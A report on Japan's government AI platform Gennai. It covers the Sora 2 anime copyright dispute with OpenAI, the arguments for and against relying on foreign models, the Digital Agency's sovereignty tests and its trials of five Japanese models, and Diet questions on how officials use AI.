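### The dispute over Sora 2

On 30 September, OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes videos with sound from written instructions. Users were soon sharing clips that closely resembled anime such as *Dragon Ball* and *Demon Slayer*. On 2 October, the day of the Gennai announcement, Akihisa Shiozaki of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party called this a "serious legal and political problem", according to Busby's *Japan sends warning to OpenAI over Sora 2 anime videos* (2025). He later suggested that the government could use Article 16 of the new AI Promotion Act to make OpenAI disclose Sora 2's specifications, filters and moderation process.

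Much of the anger was about OpenAI's "opt-out" system, which let people use a character unless its owner objected. Japanese rights holders wanted an "opt-in" system that required permission first.

The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on 6 October to take steps against copyright infringement. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, disclosed the request four days later, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025).

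Taira faced a question about Sora 2 at his press conference on 7 October. Busby, quoting the official transcript in English, reported Taira's view that OpenAI "needs to adjust or tweak" the product to comply with Japanese rules. Taira also urged large technology companies to act voluntarily. The Digital Agency's *平大臣記者会見(令和7年10月7日)* (2025), an AI-written summary of the press conference, states instead that the government would "require" compliance. The quotation is more reliable, and it is closer to pressure than to an order. The summary also covers questions about jobs and about young people confiding in ChatGPT, but none about the collaboration the agency had announced five days earlier.

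Taira gave more detail on a TBS television programme on 12 October. According to The Japan Times' report on the programme (2025), the government had asked OpenAI to:

- switch from opt-out to opt-in
- provide a way to pay rights holders when people use their characters
- delete content when rights holders ask

Taira said OpenAI had complied with the request on deletion. He did not report the same for the other two.

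OpenAI's commitments on permission are less clear. In an early October blog post, chief executive Sam Altman described the videos as "interactive fan fiction" and promised rights holders finer controls, according to Ground News' *Japanese Government Makes Formal Request For OpenAI To Stop Copyright Infringement*. By 7 October the company was reworking Sora's licensing design, which the headline of Sekiguchi's *Japan backlash pushes OpenAI to scrap Sora's opt-out model over anime lookalikes* (2025) presents as the end of opt-out. But on 10 October, when Kiuchi made his statement, OpenAI's plans still included an opt-out system, along with stronger filters and more openness about training data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2* (2025).

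In a joint statement on 31 October, *生成AI時代の創作と権利のあり方に関する共同声明* (2025), Japanese publishers wrote that the head of OpenAI had hinted at opt-in on social media but that they could not confirm it as company policy. They argued that opt-out went against the principles of Japanese copyright law and international copyright treaties. They welcomed progress in generative AI, but their complaint was not only about OpenAI, because they expected other products to cause the same problem.

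Taira's agency was adding OpenAI's models to Gennai, a government platform, while Taira pressed the company to change Sora 2. There is no sign that the dispute altered the plan for Gennai or that the agency used the collaboration as leverage. Sora 2 was a consumer video product, while the agency had promised a language model service for office work.

### The case for using foreign models now

The Digital Agency's main argument for using AI quickly is a shortage of workers. In March 2026 slides, the agency wrote that Japan's ageing population made AI unavoidable if public bodies were to maintain their services. It also argued that officials who used AI would be better at promoting it in the industries they oversee. Taira had made a similar point about the labour shortage on 7 October. These arguments would support using AI from any country, and the case for choosing American AI depends on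 American companies having the best models.

The question came up on 4 December 2025 at an advisory council on the next Priority Plan, the government's programme for digital policy. The minutes, the Digital Agency's *第11回デジタル社会構想会議 議事録* (2025), record several business leaders' views. Murakami, who works for an insurance company, warned that people tend to get emotional about "sovereign AI" and assume everything has to be Japanese. Murakami wanted the government to work out calmly which parts Japan must control and where it should use more advanced foreign technology.

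Another member, Watanabe, thought Japan would struggle to compete in general-purpose models because the United States was too strong. Watanabe saw better prospects in data from Japanese factories and hospitals, and in entertainment. Watanabe was also annoyed that some AI models treated Disney's characters as opt-in and Japanese ones as opt-out, and said Japan was not being taken seriously.

In a written submission, Hiroshi Mikitani, the founder of the online retailer Rakuten, stressed the need for speed. He estimated Japan's use of AI at about 20 percent of the American level. He asked the government to support sovereign AI and open its Japanese-language data to companies.

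In May 2026, Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama called the plan to give Japanese financial institutions access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber "a significant opportunity" to strengthen their security, according to Mondo Visione's *Press Conference By KATAYAMA Satsuki, Japan Minister Of Finance* (2026). Waiting for a Japanese equivalent could leave banks exposed. The case for foreign AI is stronger here than in most office work, such as summarising documents, where a slightly weaker model may still be good enough.

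### The case against relying on them

Kentaro Kawabe of LY Corporation, the company behind LINE and Yahoo Japan, made that last point to the council. He admitted he had at first seen little use in Japanese models because American companies were investing so much. He changed his mind after seeing how much of AI's work was routine. Customer support, for example, did not need "OpenAI or Gemini", he said. A second- or third-best Japanese model could do the job, and the fees would stay in Japan.

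Kawabe's main worry was the digital deficit, the gap between what Japan pays other countries for digital services and what it earns from them. He cited an economy ministry estimate that the deficit could reach about 45 trillion yen, including less visible payments, though he gave both 2030 and 2040 as the date. A week earlier, Makiko Kishi, an upper house member from the opposition Constitutional Democratic Party, had also cited the deficit when she called for as much domestic development as possible.

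Government purchases of Japanese models would close only a small part of this gap. Some of the money would still go abroad, because Japanese models also need advanced chips, which come mostly from American companies.

Kawabe's argument about skills seems stronger. When Yahoo Japan stopped selling cloud services, many of the engineers who could build them left for Amazon's cloud business and other foreign companies. He argued that if nobody in Japan builds the underlying systems, the country will lose the people who know how to build them. As the head of a domestic platform business, he has an interest in this conclusion, but he was describing a loss at his own company.

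Mayor Ikeda of Miyakonojo asked for help with exchange-rate risk in the cost of the Government Cloud, since most of its providers are American. Governor Muraoka of Yamaguchi wrote that a lack of specialists and fear of data leaks were holding back local governments' use of AI, and he wanted faster investment in Japanese models. A Japanese model could reduce exposure to foreign legal demands if it also ran on a Japanese company's cloud, but it would not prevent leaks caused by poor access controls.

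The remaining worry is that a supplier's service could stop. The cabinet raised this in the Priority Plan, which provides for switching to another model if an AI company has an outage or withdraws.

### AI sovereignty as government policy

By summer 2026 the cabinet had accepted much of the argument against dependence, but it had not given up foreign models. The AI Basic Plan it approved on 14 July describes Gennai as an example of AI sovereignty, meaning that the government can choose and run AI safely without depending too heavily on one company or model. In its September 2026 slides, the Digital Agency quotes this passage beside an earlier one, from the plan's December 2025 version, that deals only with getting officials to use AI.

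The Priority Plan goes further and sets three tests for Government AI. The slides date the plan to 21 July 2025, but the year is almost certainly 2026. The cabinet approved the 2025 plan on 13 June 2025, according to AiSeek's *デジタル庁、源内の利用開始3か月後に職員の生成AI利用実績を公表* (2026), and the advisory council was still discussing the next one in December. The text also describes Gennai as available across the ministries, which it became only in 2026.

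The tests apply to data, computing power, models and day-to-day operation. In plain terms they are:

- **Autonomy:** Japan can make its own decisions about the AI it uses.
- **Replaceability:** it can switch to another product or supplier.
- **Resistance to being cut off:** the AI keeps working if a company or country withdraws access.

Gennai's chat app did poorly on the last test as of March 2026, when all its listed models came from Amazon and Anthropic. Adding OpenAI would make either company easier to replace, but it would not help if the US government restricted access to all three. Such a restriction is plausible, given Katayama's statement that OpenAI would provide its cybersecurity model "in coordination with the U.S. government". But that model carries more obvious risks than an office chatbot, so her remark is not evidence that the US government approves ordinary exports of AI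 services one by one.

In fiscal 2026 the government plans to use several models in Gennai, including Japanese ones, to compare their accuracy, safety and other strengths and weaknesses, and to check whether their output leans towards particular values. In fiscal 2027 it intends to start developing a system that chooses between Japanese and foreign models, or combines them, according to the task. The system would also weigh cost against the task's difficulty or urgency.

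An automatic switch to another model would help in an outage only if the agency keeps testing the replacement, because a prompt that works well with one model may give poor results with another.

### The five Japanese models

The government is also trying to create alternatives at home. In May 2026 the Digital Agency signed contracts to test models from five Japanese companies:

| Company | Model |
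| --- | --- |
| NTT Data | tsuzumi 2 |
| SoftBank | Sarashina3 mini |
| NEC | cotomi v3 |
| Fujitsu | Takane 32B |
| Preferred Networks | PLaMo 2.0 Prime |

Some ministries are due to try each model during fiscal 2026 and assess whether it suits their work. It is unclear how far these trials have progressed. According to one of the September slides, the agency was still planning to offer the models on a trial basis. A July headline from ITmedia, a Japanese technology news site, reported that the agency was running tsuzumi and other Japanese models on Sakura Internet's cloud to secure Japan's autonomy. Using a Japanese cloud matters because a Japanese model on Amazon's servers would still depend on an American company.

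The "Mini" and "32B" in two of the names suggest fairly small models. "32B" normally refers to 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. Small models are cheaper to run and need fewer chips, which suits Kawabe's routine tasks. They are less likely to match the best American models at long, complicated work such as an agent's research for a Diet answer.

SoftBank, one of the companies on the list, is also OpenAI's partner in SB OAI Japan. Its Sarashina model is domestic, and using it need not involve OpenAI. But SoftBank could benefit whether ministries choose Sarashina or OpenAI's models, so buying from SoftBank does less to create an independent competitor than buying from a company such as Preferred Networks.

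Most of the five are also large, established companies. At the December council, another member, Ito, had warned that big central projects could draw attention away from universities and start-ups. Ito suggested that Japan also explore other kinds of AI, since it had spent less than the United States on today's large models and could change direction more cheaply.

The agency planned to open a call for bids in November 2026, run its own tests and buy the best Japanese models for use in Gennai from fiscal 2027. Whether the call opened on time is unconfirmed.

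### Performance or nationality

The Digital Agency's design principles for Gennai set two aims that may conflict: choosing models on performance, whether Japanese or foreign, and promoting Japanese models. In its May 2026 slides, the agency linked the choice of Japanese models directly to securing Japan's autonomy.

These aims are compatible if a Japanese model is the best at a task. This could happen, because the agency plans to test Japanese language skills and knowledge of Japanese law and policy, as well as reasoning, handling of long documents and the tendency to make things up. But if a foreign model drafts legal documents more accurately than all five, choosing it would follow the performance rule without helping domestic industry, while choosing a Japanese model would give officials a worse tool.

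The planned purchase partly avoids the conflict because it covers only Japanese models, which will compete with each other. Officials will then be able to choose between several Japanese and American models for each task, but they may ignore the Japanese ones if the American ones work better. In that case, the government would have paid for backup models that officials were not used to using.

A slightly weaker model may still be worth paying for if it keeps essential work going after a foreign supplier withdraws, or helps Japanese developers improve. As a form of insurance, the agency could set a minimum standard for each task and pay extra for independence among the models that meet it. The September slides do not give the weights for the criteria, so bidders and the public cannot yet tell how much performance the agency would give up.

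The agency hopes that feedback from officials will improve the Japanese models, but the ban on training with officials' inputs and outputs will make this harder because it covers Japanese developers too. They would have to rely on test results, ratings and general comments. The ban protects confidential documents but also keeps developers from training on the most detailed examples of where a model went wrong.

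### Questions about Gennai in the Diet

Two exchanges in the upper house show that politicians were also concerned about how officials would use AI, whoever made it. Neither exchange was about the OpenAI collaboration.

Kishi questioned Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto, Taira's successor, in committee on 28 November 2025. According to the record on her website, she supported using AI to check draft laws, which do not contain personal information. She was concerned about its use in decisions about individuals, because a system that relied on statistical patterns could treat someone unfairly based on what had happened to other people with similar data. Kishi, a former local government employee, gave the example of public assistance, where officials may need to visit people and hear about their circumstances.

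Matsumoto replied that people should use AI as a tool and not depend on it too much. He pointed to the ministries' chief AI officers and to guidelines that call for human judgement. He also promised to tell ministries not to let Gennai make decisions mechanically.

His answer addressed Kishi's general concern but relied on guidance and internal supervision. He did not propose a legal ban on automated decisions or a new way for people to challenge them. Human review also offers limited protection if a busy official approves nearly every recommendation.

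In May 2026, Mizuho Umemura of the opposition party Sanseito asked how much AI was reducing officials' work and how far they had used it to prepare that day's answers. She also warned against formulaic language. Matsumoto told her that staff had used Gennai to draft the answer he was giving, according to Digital Today, which relayed an ITmedia report. Staff then checked the facts, and he approved the final version.

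He said AI's share of the work was hard to quantify. He argued that faster drafting would leave more time for checking and lead to more constructive answers. This is plausible, but it depends on ministries using the time that way.

In September, the agency was still developing its dedicated app for drafting Diet answers, so staff presumably used one of Gennai's other tools in May. If they used the chat app, an American model probably helped write the minister's answer about Japan's government AI.

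Gennai later drew lighter attention when the Digital Agency published a manga on 30 November 2026 that portrayed Gennai as a person. Ken Akamatsu, a parliamentary vice-minister and former manga artist, drew it. However, ITmedia reported that some critics thought the agency had more urgent things to do after a recent data leak.
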